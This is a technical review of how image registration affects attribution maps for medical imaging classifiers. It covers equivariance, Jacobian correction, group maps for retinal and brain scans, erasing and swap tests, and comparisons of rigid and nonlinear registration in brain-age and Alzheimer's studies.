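The left side is the gradient map of the moved image, as in design A. The right side is the gradient map of the original image, moved afterwards, as in design B. The two are identical, and this property is called equivariance.

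For example, suppose a function takes five pixels in a ring, multiplies each by its right-hand neighbour and adds up the products. Shifting the image around the ring doesn't change the result. The gradient at each pixel is the sum of its two neighbours, so the image (3, 1, 0, 0, 0) has the map (1, 3, 1, 0, 3). If the image moves one place to the right, to (0, 3, 1, 0, 0), the map also moves one place to the right, to (3, 1, 3, 1, 0).

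Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, prove this result and extend it to methods that use a baseline image. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the image. Perturbation methods replace pixels with those of the baseline. Both are equivariant if the permutation leaves the baseline unchanged, as it does when the baseline is all black.

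An average brain doesn't meet this condition, because a shift moves it. Taylor and colleagues tried both a black image and the average of their test scans as the reference for DeepLIFT, and got almost the same regional results. They could use an average brain because their scans were aligned. In design B, the average would have to move with each scan. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proves that, when the reference moves with the image, a variant of integrated gradients is equivariant for reflections and for rotations by multiples of 90 degrees.

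### Where the agreement breaks down

The proof requires the model's output to stay the same when the image is shifted. A linear classifier on raw pixels doesn't meet this condition. Its gradient map is always its weights $w$, so explaining a shifted image gives $w$ again, while shifting the finished map gives $Pw$, which has its high scores at different pixels.

Convolutional networks are only roughly shift-invariant, partly because of pooling. If a layer keeps the larger value from each pair of pixels, the row (0, 5, 5, 0) becomes (5, 5). Shifting the row right by one pixel gives (0, 0, 5, 5), which becomes (0, 5), so even the sum changes. Many networks, including those of Hofmann and colleagues, also flatten the last feature maps into one list and give every position its own weight, which lets them use absolute position. Random shifts during training, such as those of Levakov and colleagues,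 encourage a network to give similar outputs for shifted scans but don't guarantee it.

Registration is also rarely a permutation, because it interpolates between voxels. For example, a half-pixel shift can replace each pixel with the average of itself and its neighbour. Repeating this shift enough times turns any image a uniform grey. A network whose output never changed under the shift would have to give the grey image the same score as the original, so its output could depend only on mean brightness. No useful network can meet the condition exactly, so the equality holds at best approximately.

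Nonlinear registration should often change a network's output. An older person's ventricles may be much larger than the template's, and registration shrinks them to fit. If a brain-age network relies on ventricle size, it should give a different estimate after registration. The attribution map of the registered scan then differs from the warped map of the native scan because registration has removed some of the evidence.

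Networks in the two designs can also learn different features during training. In design A, a network can learn what brightness to expect at each position. In design B, position is a much weaker clue, so the network has to recognise the structure from its surroundings. The group maps could therefore differ even if both networks are equivariant.

### Measuring whether a map moves with the image

Crabbé and van der Schaar also offer a way to measure how closely an attribution method $e$ follows the image. For a set $G$ of transformations, they compute

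$$\text{Equiv}_G(e,x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} s\big[e(gx),\; g\,e(x)\big],$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two maps that are equal up to a positive factor and 0 for two maps with no overlap. The score compares the map of each transformed image with the transformed map of the original. If a linear classifier had a single nonzero weight on a ring of ten pixels, only the zero shift would match, and it would score 0.1. A companion measure, invariance, drops the second transformation and compares $e(gx)$ with $e(x)$ directly. It suits explanations without a position, such as a list of the training examples that influenced a prediction most.

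They tested twelve explanation methods on classifiers of heartbeat recordings, molecules, three-dimensional shapes, text and small images, each suited to one kind of transformation. For pictures of clothing, they used a convolutional network and all 100 shifts in a ten-by-ten set, and averaged the scores over 500 test images. When the classifier was exactly invariant, any score below 1 had to come from the explanation method. Gradient SHAP and feature permutation consistently scored below 1 because they rely on random baselines, which change under a shift.

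The results for nearly invariant classifiers matter more for brain scans. The researchers replaced the final global pooling of a convolutional network with flattening, then trained it on randomly shifted examples. Its predictions hardly changed when the input moved, but its attribution maps followed the input much less closely. Similarly, a network for ordinary photographs, tested with rotations and reflections, kept its predictions almost invariant throughout training while the equivariance of its gradients fell sharply. A stable prediction is therefore poor evidence that moving an attribution map is as good as computing a new one for the moved image.

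Levakov and colleagues' networks resemble the flattened network in this test, with random shifts in training and fully connected layers at the end. Their maps may have the same weakness, although heartbeats and clothing are very different from brain scans. A low score also doesn't always mean that the attribution method is at fault, because an accurate map should change if the network relies on different pixels after a shift.

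Later work has tried to improve the maps or the networks. *DAVE* (2026) averages over slightly transformed copies of the input to keep the parts of a map that move with the image and suppress the rest. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) change the classifier. They search for the image regions that support its prediction, then train it to rely on the corresponding regions after a transformation such as a flip. For one image classifier, their measure of attribution stability rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell by 0.28 percentage points. They warn that training two maps to match is not enough, because the maps can agree while the classifier remains sensitive to the transformation.

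### Warping a map changes its total

Design B also distorts a region's total score when the transformation stretches or shrinks tissue. Suppose a region covers 100 voxels in the native scan, each with a score of 0.01, for a total of 1. If registration stretches the region to 200 template voxels, interpolation gives each of them a score of 0.01 and the total becomes 2, although the network's decision hasn't changed.

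The Jacobian determinant corrects this. Let $\varphi$ take each template point $x$ to its matching point in the scan, and let $m$ be the native map. The rule for changing variables in an integral says that

$$\int_{R} m(\varphi(x))\, J(x)\, dx = \int_{\varphi(R)} m(y)\, dy$$

for a template region $R$ and the matching region $\varphi(R)$ in the scan. In the example, $J = 0.5$, so each of the 200 scores becomes 0.005 and the total is 1 again. If every native score is 1, the formula simply gives the region's volume in the scan. *Complement receptor C3ar1 deficiency does not alter brain structure or functional connectivity*, a study of mice, uses this to measure brain volume: it sums the determinants over all voxels of the template brain. The determinants there come from the rigid, affine and nonlinear steps combined. All the steps count, since an affine step that enlarges a brain by 10 percent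 in each direction raises an uncorrected total by a third.

Without the correction, differences in anatomy can look like differences in relevance. Suppose LRP gives a structure a total relevance of 1, spread evenly, in each of two people, but the structure has 100 voxels in the first person and 200 in the second. Each voxel then scores 0.01 in the first person's native map and 0.005 in the second's. If the structure has 200 voxels in the template, the uncorrected maps show twice as much relevance for the first person, at every voxel and in total. Multiplying the maps by their determinants, 0.5 and 1, makes them the same.

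Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues (2025) later made the same point about native maps in *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*. A given amount of LRP relevance spreads over more voxels in a larger region, so the score per voxel depends on the region's size. To compare relevance with the thickness and volume of brain structures in 1,855 people, they summed the scores in each region of each person's own scan. This requires software that can outline the regions in every scan, but no warp or determinant. The strongest correlation they found was 0.69, between the volume of a lateral ventricle and its total relevance.

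Neither Levakov and colleagues nor Hofmann and colleagues, in either study, describe multiplying the warped maps by the determinant. Levakov and colleagues did divide each map by a single number, which removes a factor common to the whole brain but can't correct for a warp that shrinks a ventricle and enlarges a hippocampus. Omitting the determinant probably did not create their main result, because an uncorrected warp lowers the ventricles' total relevance in a person whose ventricles are larger than the template's. The omission could matter more for the 2021 comparison of young and old people, in which the amygdala had more relevance in the older group. If the amygdala is smaller in older people, the same total relevance would give higher scores per voxel.

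Researchers should correct the scores to preserve the total if they want to know how much a structure contributed to the output. If they want to know how strongly each cubic millimetre of the person's own tissue counted, they should leave the scores as they are. Researchers face the same choice in voxel-based morphometry, a method for comparing the amount of tissue at each point of the brain.

The total must also be meaningful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) classifies methods by whether their scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. The scores from integrated gradients do, unlike those from a plain gradient map. The sum of a gradient map over a region is still useful as an estimate of how much the output would change if the whole region became slightly brighter. LRP is meant to preserve the total, but this can fail unnoticed. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and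 colleagues, 2026) extended an existing LRP method to five newer image networks without adding the rules that their layers require. Relevance either fell to zero deep in the network or grew several times over, yet the maps still located the object well. Correcting such a map with a determinant can't make its regional totals meaningful.

### Which questions each design can answer

Design A can show which template positions are informative once registration has removed some of the differences between heads, but not what a network would use in unregistered scans, where heads may differ in size, shape and position. Anyone applying the network to a new patient must also register the patient's scan first, and a registration error can change the prediction as well as the map.

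Design B can explain a network that works on native scans. A bad registration can still distort the map, but it doesn't change the prediction. Researchers can also switch to another template or registration program without retraining, then check how much the group map depends on that choice. But design B doesn't align the maps any more accurately. A three-millimetre error blurs the average map whether it is introduced before or after training, and in design B the network can't adapt to it.

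To test whether registering the images first improves the classifier or changes the features it uses, researchers would need to train several networks of each design on the same people, with the same architecture and voxel size. They would then need to compare the differences between designs with the differences among networks of the same design. Hofmann and colleagues' two ensembles differed in too many other ways to answer this question.

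## What can be learned from attribution maps in a common space?

Once attribution maps share coordinates, a single map can summarise a class of images. Engelmann and colleagues defined the aligned image modality for this purpose. Brain scans need registration to meet the definition. Chest X-rays tend to meet it roughly as they are, and the retinal photographs in their study needed only a flip of every right eye. To check the alignment, they averaged 1,714 photographs. The optic disc was still visible in the average image, and the fovea, the small pit that gives the sharpest vision, was faintly visible.

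### One map for each disease

Their map for a label $l$, such as glaucoma, is a weighted average:

$$E^{l} = \frac{1}{n(l)} \sum_{i=1}^{n(l)} \hat{p}_i(l)\, E_i^{l}$$

Here $n(l)$ is the number of images that actually show the disease, $E_i^{l}$ is the attribution map of image $i$ for that label, and $\hat{p}_i(l)$ is the network's predicted probability that the image shows it. Images in which the network barely recognised the disease get less weight because their maps are noisy. The researchers left out images without the disease, since these could dominate the map of a rare disease. They used only images that the network had not been trained on, to avoid averaging patterns it had memorised.

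The formula divides by the number of images, so a disease that the network recognises less confidently gets a fainter map. If the network gave every glaucoma image a probability of 0.6 and every retinal detachment image a probability of 0.9, the formula would scale two equally strong sets of maps to 60 and 90 percent of their original height. Comparing where the maps of two diseases peak is therefore safer than comparing how high they peak.

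The photographs came from a collection of 13,047 at Tsukazaki Hospital in Japan. Engelmann and colleagues kept the images of healthy eyes and of the three most common diseases, and used them to train a ResNet18, a small standard convolutional network. They measured its accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The network reached 0.98 for retinal detachment, 0.92 for glaucoma and 0.93 for diabetic retinopathy.

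These diseases make a good test because they show up in different places. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, so its signs should lie close to the optic disc. Diabetic retinopathy causes small bleeds all over the retina and new blood vessels mainly around the disc. A detachment can occur anywhere but is more common in the upper outer quarter of the retina. The three average Grad-CAM maps matched these patterns. Without alignment, the researchers could have said that Grad-CAM highlighted the area near the disc in some photographs they had inspected, but not that it generally did so for glaucoma.

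Unexpectedly, the glaucoma map had high scores at the left and right edges of the retina, and the detachment map had some in the bottom right corner of the frame, where there is no retina. There are two possible explanations, which the average map can't distinguish. Grad-CAM maps are coarse, so the scores could have spread from nearby tissue. The network could also have found a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in these data but has nothing to do with the disease.

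### Erasing the same pixels from every image

Engelmann and colleagues devised a test called Progressive Erasing Plus Progressive Restoration (PEPPR) to find out whether the network depends on the regions that the map highlights. They averaged the three disease maps into one overall map and ranked all pixels by their score. Then they replaced the lowest-ranked 5 percent of pixels with random noise in every image, measured the AUC for each disease, erased another 5 percent, and repeated this until no original pixels were left. In a second run, they started from pure noise and restored the pixels from least to most important. They never retrained the network. They could use one mask for all the images only because the images were aligned.

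The second run checks for duplicated information. Suppose both the centre and the edge of the retina show signs of a disease. Erasing the edge then doesn't reduce performance, because the centre is still there, so the edge looks useless. Restoring the edge alone shows that it would have been enough.

Erasing the lower-ranked half of the pixels barely reduced the AUC for any of the diseases. For glaucoma, the top 5 percent of the image was enough for an AUC above 0.8. In the second run, the AUCs rose almost steadily as pixels returned. Glaucoma was already fairly easy to recognise from the outer parts of the image, but its AUC still jumped when the last 5 percent, which contained the optic disc, came back.

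Surprisingly, the network did better than chance with only the lowest-ranked 5 percent of pixels, reaching AUCs between 0.6 and 0.7, although these pixels show no retina. Something outside the retina therefore correlates with the diagnosis in this collection, possibly an artefact of how the hospital took or stored the photographs. It is easy to miss in single maps because the scores outside the retina are low. The network doesn't need this information, since erasing those pixels made little difference. It is still unknown what the information is, or how it would affect a network trained on the same data in another way.

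The test has two weaknesses. During training, the researchers randomly replaced between 5 and 40 percent of the image with noise in about three out of ten images. A network trained this way should tolerate a lot of erasing in any order, so erasing pixels at random would show how much of the result is due to the ranking. The ranking also combines all three diseases, so a pixel that matters only for detachment can rank low.

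### Totals for named regions

For the retina, a reader needs to recognise only a few landmarks. The brain has well over a hundred named regions, and an atlas in template space makes it possible to give each one a number. Böhle and colleagues used three such numbers. For one person's map $m$ and a region $r$ of $|r|$ voxels, they are

$$S_r = \sum_{v \in r} m(v), \qquad D_r = \frac{S_r}{|r|}, \qquad G_r = \frac{S_r}{\bar{S}_r^{\,\text{healthy}}}$$

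where the last denominator is the average sum for that region in healthy people. They called $D_r$ the relevance density and $G_r$ the gain.

A region's total relevance (sum), its relevance per voxel (density) and the ratio of its relevance to the healthy average (gain) can rank regions differently. Suppose a region of 10,000 voxels has a total relevance of 50 in a patient and 40 in the average healthy person, while a region of 500 voxels has 5 and 1. The larger region has the higher sum, but the smaller one has twice the density (0.01 against 0.005) and four times the gain (5 against 1.25). The sum is suited to finding where most of the score came from, and the gain to finding what sets this patient apart.

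The gain is a ratio with relevance in healthy people as its denominator, and it becomes unstable because healthy people have little relevance for Alzheimer's disease. LRP has a setting, β, that controls how strongly evidence against the disease counts, and higher values leave more of the map near zero. When Böhle and colleagues changed β, the ten highest regions changed least for the sum, more for the density, and a good deal for the gain. The gain is also the measure that ranked the temporal lobe highest. At their main setting, its leading regions were the hippocampus, the amygdala, the transverse temporal gyrus and the planum temporale. The last two lie in and beside the hearing cortex.

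Residual misalignment makes attribution totals less certain for small regions. If a region is a cube 15 mm wide, a 3 mm error along one axis moves a fifth of its contents into the neighbouring region. The hippocampus and the amygdala are small and touch each other, so a difference between their totals is less reliable than a difference between the totals of two lobes.

Researchers can also use region totals to compare individuals. Böhle and colleagues picked two patients whom the network had labelled with more than 90 percent confidence and whose regional profiles were as different as possible. In one, most of the evidence came from the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus. In the other, it came largely from frontal areas, with some from the upper temporal lobe. An average map would show both patterns faintly, without showing that they came from different people. Böhle and colleagues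 suggest that the network may have learned to recognise subtypes of the disease, which other studies have described. Testing this would require patients whose subtype is known.

### Does a region's score follow its shrinkage?

The atlas gives each person a score for the hippocampus, which researchers can compare with its size. Using LRP, Böhle and colleagues found a correlation of −0.56 between the two, which persisted at a β of 0.25 but weakened to −0.36 at a β of 1.

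Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues (2021), in *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*, found a much closer link between hippocampal volume and hippocampal relevance. They trained on 663 people and tested the maps on a separate German sample of 474, where the correlation was −0.87. Ten further networks, each trained on a slightly different nine tenths of the data, had a median correlation of −0.84, but the weakest was only −0.44.

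Part of the difference may come from the images. Dyrba and colleagues multiplied the registered maps of grey matter by the local change in volume, so a shrunken hippocampus stayed darker after registration stretched it. They calculated hippocampal volume from the same processed images and the same atlas region. The network therefore received the volume almost directly, as brightness. Part of the correlation also isn't specific to the hippocampus, since its volume correlated at −0.62 with relevance across the whole brain. People with more advanced disease have smaller hippocampi and higher scores, and LRP distributes the score over the map, so a higher score produces more relevance overall.

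The network probably relied heavily on the size of the hippocampus. In the German sample, the network separated patients with dementia from healthy people with a balanced accuracy of 85.5 percent, while a simple threshold on hippocampal volume reached 88.4 percent.

A high regional total doesn't show what the network detected there. Böhle and colleagues point out that their maps can't be used to tell shrinkage from a change of shape, or to determine whether a pattern in one region matters only when another region looks a certain way. Low totals are even harder to interpret. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues note that a classifier may need only a few regions to reach its best accuracy, so a region without relevance may be just as diseased as the ones it uses.

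### Checking a map against other studies

Brain researchers usually publish their findings as lists of template coordinates, so anyone with a map in the same space can compare it with those findings without the original scans. Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, did this with 77 studies that had used voxel-based morphometry to look for tissue loss. The studies covered 3,817 people and reported 773 locations. A standard program placed a Gaussian blob around each location, added up the blobs and kept the places where they overlapped more than chance would explain.

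They registered the scans of 250 patients and 252 healthy people nonlinearly to MNI152 and trained convolutional networks on the grey matter. They did not add the usual shifted and rotated copies of the training scans, because they expected these to blur the boundaries of the regions they hoped to see. The best design was 87 percent accurate. They made one average map with each of three methods: LRP, integrated gradients, and guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies an enlarged Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. For comparison, they also mapped the weights of a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier.

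Integrated gradients had the highest Dice overlap with the meta-analysis, at 0.550, followed by guided Grad-CAM at 0.540, LRP at 0.502 and the SVM at 0.479. Even the highest score is only a moderate match. Wang and colleagues tried 850 combinations of smoothing and threshold for every map (17 levels of smoothing and 50 thresholds) and reported the one that agreed best with the meta-analysis. They varied the smoothing because nobody knows exactly how much went into the 77 studies. But thresholds fixed in advance would probably give lower scores, and differences of one or two hundredths between methods could easily change.

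The advantage over the linear classifier is also uncertain. When Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2025) returned to the comparison in *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, the three network maps scored the same as before, but the SVM's score fell to 0.363. This time they mapped the SVM's "activation patterns", a term that usually refers to how strongly each voxel varies with the classifier's output. This change in how the SVM's map was made increased the lead of integrated gradients over the SVM from 0.07 to 0.19.

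A match with the meta-analysis is evidence that the classifier and the map are plausible together, but weaker evidence that the map is faithful to the network. If a network used only the hippocampus, a perfectly accurate map would cover one small part of the diseased tissue and score low. A poor attribution method that highlighted every region with tissue loss would score higher, whatever the network had used.

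Wang and colleagues also tested the methods on images with a signal at a known location. They made 10,000 noisy images from the scans of 250 healthy people and brightened the hippocampus by a random amount in half of them. Integrated gradients again came first, with a Dice overlap of 0.80 with the hippocampus, and the SVM came last with 0.74. When all 10,000 images came from one person's scan, and the anatomy was therefore perfectly aligned, integrated gradients scored 0.70, the SVM 0.69, guided Grad-CAM 0.59 and LRP 0.58. A linear classifier can thus give a better map than some attribution methods applied to a network, at least for a simple change in brightness at a fixed position.

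### Swapping patches between brains

Registration also allows experiments on the images themselves. Occlusion is a particular problem in Alzheimer's disease because the disease also removes brain tissue, so a healthy scan with a hole in it may look more like a patient's. Nigri, Ziviani and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep CNNs for MRI-Based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, proposed the swap test, which instead replaces part of the scan with the same part of another person's brain.

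To explain why a network labelled scan $I$ as Alzheimer's disease, the test takes a reference scan $R$ from a healthy person whom the network labelled correctly. It copies a cube from $I$ into the same position in $R$, runs the network on the combined image and repeats this for every cube. Then it does the same with other references and averages the results. In the form that Munroe and colleagues give, the score of cube $p$ over $K$ references is

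$$H(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[f\!\left(R_k^{\,p \leftarrow I}\right) - f(R_k)\right]$$

where $f$ is the predicted probability of the disease and $R_k^{\,p \leftarrow I}$ is the reference with the cube copied in. If a healthy scan has a probability of 0.1, and 0.4 after it receives the patient's left hippocampus, that cube scores 0.3 for this reference. For a scan that the network labelled healthy, the references are patients, and the test looks for cubes that lower the probability.

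Nigri and colleagues used cubes 20 voxels wide, five references, and a central block of 100 × 100 × 100 voxels from each scan. If the cubes don't overlap, this takes 625 runs of the network per patient. Smaller cubes would give a sharper but noisier map. On unregistered scans the test would be meaningless, since the cube with the patient's hippocampus might replace a piece of the healthy person's ventricle.

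One experiment compared the swap test with occlusion on four networks, using 50 scans. It first measured how far a scan's map moved when the scan was changed slightly. The maps moved by 15 to 17 with the swap test and by 25 to 42 with occlusion, while maps of different people were 30.6 apart on average. So with occlusion, a slightly changed scan could get a map as different as another person's on three of the four networks. The experiment then reversed both tests, changing everything except the cube. A cube that raises the score when it is present should lower it when it alone is missing, so the normal and reversed maps should correlate negatively. The correlations ranged from −0.36 to −0.64 for the swap test and from −0.06 to 0.22 for occlusion.

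These results are good evidence against occlusion with a uniform patch on this kind of scan. They are weaker evidence that the swap test is accurate, because both measures compare a method with itself, and averaging over five references would make almost any map more stable.

The combined images aren't quite natural either. Nigri and colleagues used only affine registration, so folds often won't line up at the edge of the cube, and the network may react to the seam. Swapping cubes between two healthy people would show how large this effect is. Evidence that involves two places at once is a harder problem. If a patient's left and right hippocampus have shrunk equally, copying only the left one into a healthy brain creates an asymmetry that neither person has, and a network that is sensitive to asymmetry would respond to it.

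### Testing for differences between groups

Recent studies treat attribution maps in template space like brain scans and run a statistical test at every voxel. On a grid of 8.5 million voxels, tests with a 5 percent false positive rate would mark about 425,000 voxels as significant even if two groups didn't differ, so these studies need a strict correction for the number of tests. *Explainable 3D vision transformer framework for detecting brain anomalies* (2026) applied the usual voxel-based morphometry procedure to the maps of four groups of people with Parkinson's disease. It smoothed the maps, adjusted for sex and head size, and made this correction.

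Even a significant difference between group maps needs careful interpretation when the classifier was trained to separate the same groups. Correctly labelled patients score higher than correctly labelled healthy people by definition, and with LRP a higher score means more total relevance. The maps will therefore differ, and the location of the difference is the informative part. Age can also affect the comparison. *Rate of brain aging associates with future executive function* (2025) used design B and carried the maps of both children and older adults to MNI152. If children's brains fit this adult template less closely, their group map will be more blurred, even if the network relies on the same structures.

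*Deep learning‐based MRI analysis reveals Lewy body co‐pathology accelerates brain aging* (2026) subtracted the average brain-age map of healthy people from those of several patient groups. Patients who had signs of both Alzheimer's disease and Lewy bodies, another kind of protein deposit, had higher values in and around the medial temporal lobe. The researchers treat this as a source of hypotheses, not as direct evidence of tissue loss there.

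Large samples make an average map steadier, but they don't guarantee that the network works well. In *Generalizable and explainable deep learning for brain MRI*, Juglan, Ligero and colleagues (2026) trained networks to estimate age and sex from the scans of 34,918 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Their best network estimated age with a mean error of 2.7 years on other UK Biobank scans, and 5.0, 5.1 and 5.8 years on three outside collections. The average maps still looked much the same across all four sets of scans, which the researchers take as a sign that the network may have learned general anatomical features. But the maps all came from one network with fixed weights, so some similarity is expected, and readers could not tell from it that the error had about doubled. The maps for age and for sex also highlighted largely the same areas, including the brainstem and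 central brain structures.

*Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps* (Jelitzki, Reichenbach and Windberger, 2026) compares seven networks trained on registered, skull-stripped scans of 101 people with schizophrenia and 91 healthy people. The networks didn't differ significantly in accuracy, but their Grad-CAM maps disagreed, and for some networks most of the scores were outside the brain. The researchers kept the two networks with the most plausible maps and tested each for differences between patients and healthy people. For both networks, the differences were mainly in frontal regions, which earlier studies of schizophrenia also report.

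This agreement disappeared at the level of voxels. When Jelitzki and colleagues took the one percent of voxels with the strongest difference for each network, the two sets had no voxel in common. They found an overlap only after they relaxed the threshold to include everything in each network's significant cluster. The right superior frontal gyrus and part of the right inferior frontal gyrus then appeared in both networks' separate results and in the overlap. An atlas can give two separate spots the same name if they lie in one large region, so matching region names are weaker evidence than they seem. The networks had also been selected for plausible maps before the comparison, which makes agreement with earlier studies less surprising.

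## Does the type of registration change what a classifier relies on?

Researchers who register scans before training also have to decide how much of each person's anatomy the registration may change. Suppose a person has 40 ml of fluid in the ventricles and a brain of 1,200 ml, while the template has 25 ml and 1,800 ml. Rigid registration leaves both volumes unchanged. Affine registration enlarges the whole brain by half, so the ventricles grow to 60 ml but remain the same share of the brain. A perfect nonlinear registration shrinks the ventricles to 25 ml, the same as for everybody else. Their original enlargement then shows up only in the deformation field and in any traces that the warping leaves in the image.

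A network can learn from the absolute size of the ventricles after rigid registration, but only from their relative size after affine registration. After a perfect nonlinear registration, it would need evidence other than ventricle size. Real nonlinear registration leaves errors of about three millimetres, so some differences in shape remain.

Some researchers don't register the scans at all. *A voxel-level approach to brain age prediction* (2023) describes a network that estimates an age for every voxel of an unregistered scan. The network's developers didn't even shift and rotate the scans, because interpolation smooths the image, and they avoided nonlinear registration because it distorts the shapes that help predict age.

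### Equal accuracy, different evidence

Dinsdale, Bluemke and colleagues (2021), in *Learning patterns of the ageing brain in MRI using deep convolutional networks*, compared linear and nonlinear registration. They trained networks to estimate age from 12,802 UK Biobank scans and tested them on another 6,885. Their conference abstract describes an early version of the experiment, which used 20 evenly spaced slices of each scan and combined the estimates of three networks that differed only in their starting weights. They trained this ensemble once on linearly registered scans and once on nonlinearly registered versions of the same scans, and its accuracy did not differ significantly.

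To see which parts of the brain the estimates depended on, Dinsdale and colleagues added attention gates to the network, which learn to strengthen the features at some positions and weaken them at others. They also computed gradient maps after training, and the two methods agreed. With nonlinear registration, the high scores were concentrated at the ventricles, where the registration had stretched brain tissue and squeezed the fluid to match the template. With linear registration, the high scores covered a far larger part of the brain. The researchers conclude that artefacts of nonlinear registration can drive a network's estimates, and that such a network can miss subtle signs of ageing.

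They also averaged the scans of people with estimated ages between 45 and 50, and separately those with estimated ages between 75 and 80. The two average brains looked clearly different after linear registration but only subtly different after nonlinear registration. This is weaker evidence about the networks than the attention maps, because older people tend to have larger ventricles. Linearly registered averages of younger and older people would therefore look different regardless of what the network used, and nonlinear registration would hide much of that difference.

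Attribution maps can peak at the ventricles even without nonlinear registration, so a peak there doesn't prove that registration caused it. Levakov and colleagues trained on scans without nonlinear registration, and their maps peaked in and around the ventricles. *A deep learning model for brain age prediction* (Dartora, Marseglia and colleagues, 2024) used only rigid registration, and its average SmoothGrad map was strongest around the ventricles and in the temporal and insular regions. Ventricles grow with age, so they are useful for predicting brain age under any type of registration. Dinsdale and colleagues' result is distinctive because the rest of the brain mattered so little after nonlinear registration.

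A different attribution method gave similar results. *Voxel-level Importance Maps for Interpretable Brain Age Estimation* (2021) trained a second network to add as much noise as possible to each voxel without spoiling the age estimate, and treated the voxels that received little noise as important. On nonlinearly registered scans, these were mainly in the ventricles and the hippocampus. The researchers expected linear registration to highlight the cortex as well, with slightly lower accuracy. But they also gave another possible reason why the cortex did not stand out. Their sample was aged 44 to 73, and changes in the cortex become more noticeable after 65.

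### What the age estimates show without a map

If two types of registration lead networks to use different evidence, the networks should make different mistakes, which can be checked without an attribution map. In *Accurate brain age prediction with lightweight deep neural networks*, Peng, Gong and colleagues (2020) trained five networks on each of four versions of the same 2,590 UK Biobank scans: linearly registered, nonlinearly registered, reduced to grey matter, and reduced to white matter. The mean error in predicted age was 2.80 years with linear registration and 2.73 with nonlinear registration.

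Dinsdale and colleagues calculated each person's brain-age gap, the estimated age minus the true age. The gaps from two networks correlated more strongly if both had been trained on the same version of the scans. So networks with nearly equal average errors were wrong about partly different people. As an example, they describe two people of the same age whose brains had shrunk to different degrees. The linear and nonlinear networks gave different estimates for these two people.

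Averaging several networks gives an idea of how much their evidence differs. If the errors of two networks have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

Averaging gains nothing when $\rho = 1$ and reduces the spread by about 5 percent when $\rho = 0.8$. Peng and colleagues found the largest gains for the pairs of networks that agreed least, which had usually been trained on different versions of the scans. But the total gain was small. Averaging five networks trained on nonlinearly registered scans gave an error of 2.62 years, and averaging all twenty networks gave 2.58. Most of what a network could learn about age seems to have been available in every version of the scans.

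Roibu (2023), in *Deep Learning Approaches to Multimodal MRI Brain Age Estimation*, measured how much information about age goes into the deformation itself. He trained separate networks for women and men on 57 kinds of image from the UK Biobank. One kind was the map of Jacobian determinants, which records only how much the registration stretched or shrank each location.

| Input | Mean error, women (years) | Mean error, men (years) |
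|---|---|---|
| Linearly registered scan | 2.34 | 2.52 |
| Nonlinearly registered scan | 2.24 | 2.47 |
| Jacobian determinants alone | 3.32 | 3.49 |

Networks given only the determinants explained 68 percent of the variation in women's ages, so nonlinear registration moves a lot of information about age from the scan into the field. Surprisingly, the nonlinearly registered scans still gave slightly better estimates than linearly registered scans, which keep most of the differences in shape. Either enough traces of those differences remain after nonlinear registration, or the closer alignment makes up for their loss by making other signs of age easier to learn. We can't tell from the errors which explanation is right.

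The linearly and nonlinearly registered scans still had much in common. They were one of the few pairs of image types whose brain-age gaps remained related after Roibu controlled for all the other types. This fits the small gain Peng and colleagues got from combining them.

Researchers can also deliberately use the deformation as the classifier's input. *Unlocking Neural Transparency* (2025) does this for Alzheimer's disease, with Jacobian maps computed from 1,557 scans. An attribution map for such a network shows which local volume changes affected the output, whereas a map for an ordinary scan mixes the effects of volume and brightness.

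### When the skull matters more than the registration

For Alzheimer's disease, the most complete comparison found little visible effect of registration. Tinauer and colleagues trained nine kinds of model on 264 scans of 128 patients and 378 scans of 290 healthy people, all from one scanner. They used no registration, linear registration or nonlinear registration, and with each they either left the skull in the image, removed it, or left it in but trained the network to keep its relevance inside the brain, a technique they call Graz+.

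Tinauer and colleagues describe their linear registration as affine, but report running FLIRT with six degrees of freedom. That makes it rigid, so differences in head size remained in the images. By comparison, *Multimodal Three-Class Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (2026) specifies twelve degrees of freedom for its affine step. The linear registration that the UK Biobank supplies also evens out head size, according to Peng and colleagues. "Linear" therefore probably means something different in Tinauer and colleagues' experiment than in Dinsdale and colleagues', and only Tinauer and colleagues' network could use the absolute size of a brain.

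The researchers tested the nine models on five parts of the data in turn. The table gives each model's balanced accuracy in percent and its spread across the five parts.

| Treatment of the skull | No registration | Rigid | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in | 71.3 ± 2.9 | 74.3 ± 3.8 | 77.6 ± 4.4 |
| Removed | 77.7 ± 4.4 | 79.5 ± 3.3 | 82.1 ± 5.1 |
| Left in, Graz+ training | 80.7 ± 4.8 | 86.2 ± 6.0 | 83.5 ± 5.9 |

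Both types of registration improved accuracy in every row. Averaged over the rows, accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher with nonlinear registration than with no registration. Averaged over the columns, it was 9.1 points higher with Graz+ than with ordinary training on the whole head. The best result came from rigid registration with Graz+. Tinauer and colleagues, citing Dinsdale and colleagues, suggest that artefacts of nonlinear registration may explain why it did worse than rigid registration with Graz+. But the difference is only 2.7 points, each model's accuracy has a spread of about six points, and nonlinear registration did better in the other two rows.

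All the accuracies may also be a little too high, because the researchers had no separate test set and selected the ordinary networks by their accuracy on the same parts of the data used for the reported results. This matters less for comparing the columns than for judging how well any one model would do on new patients.

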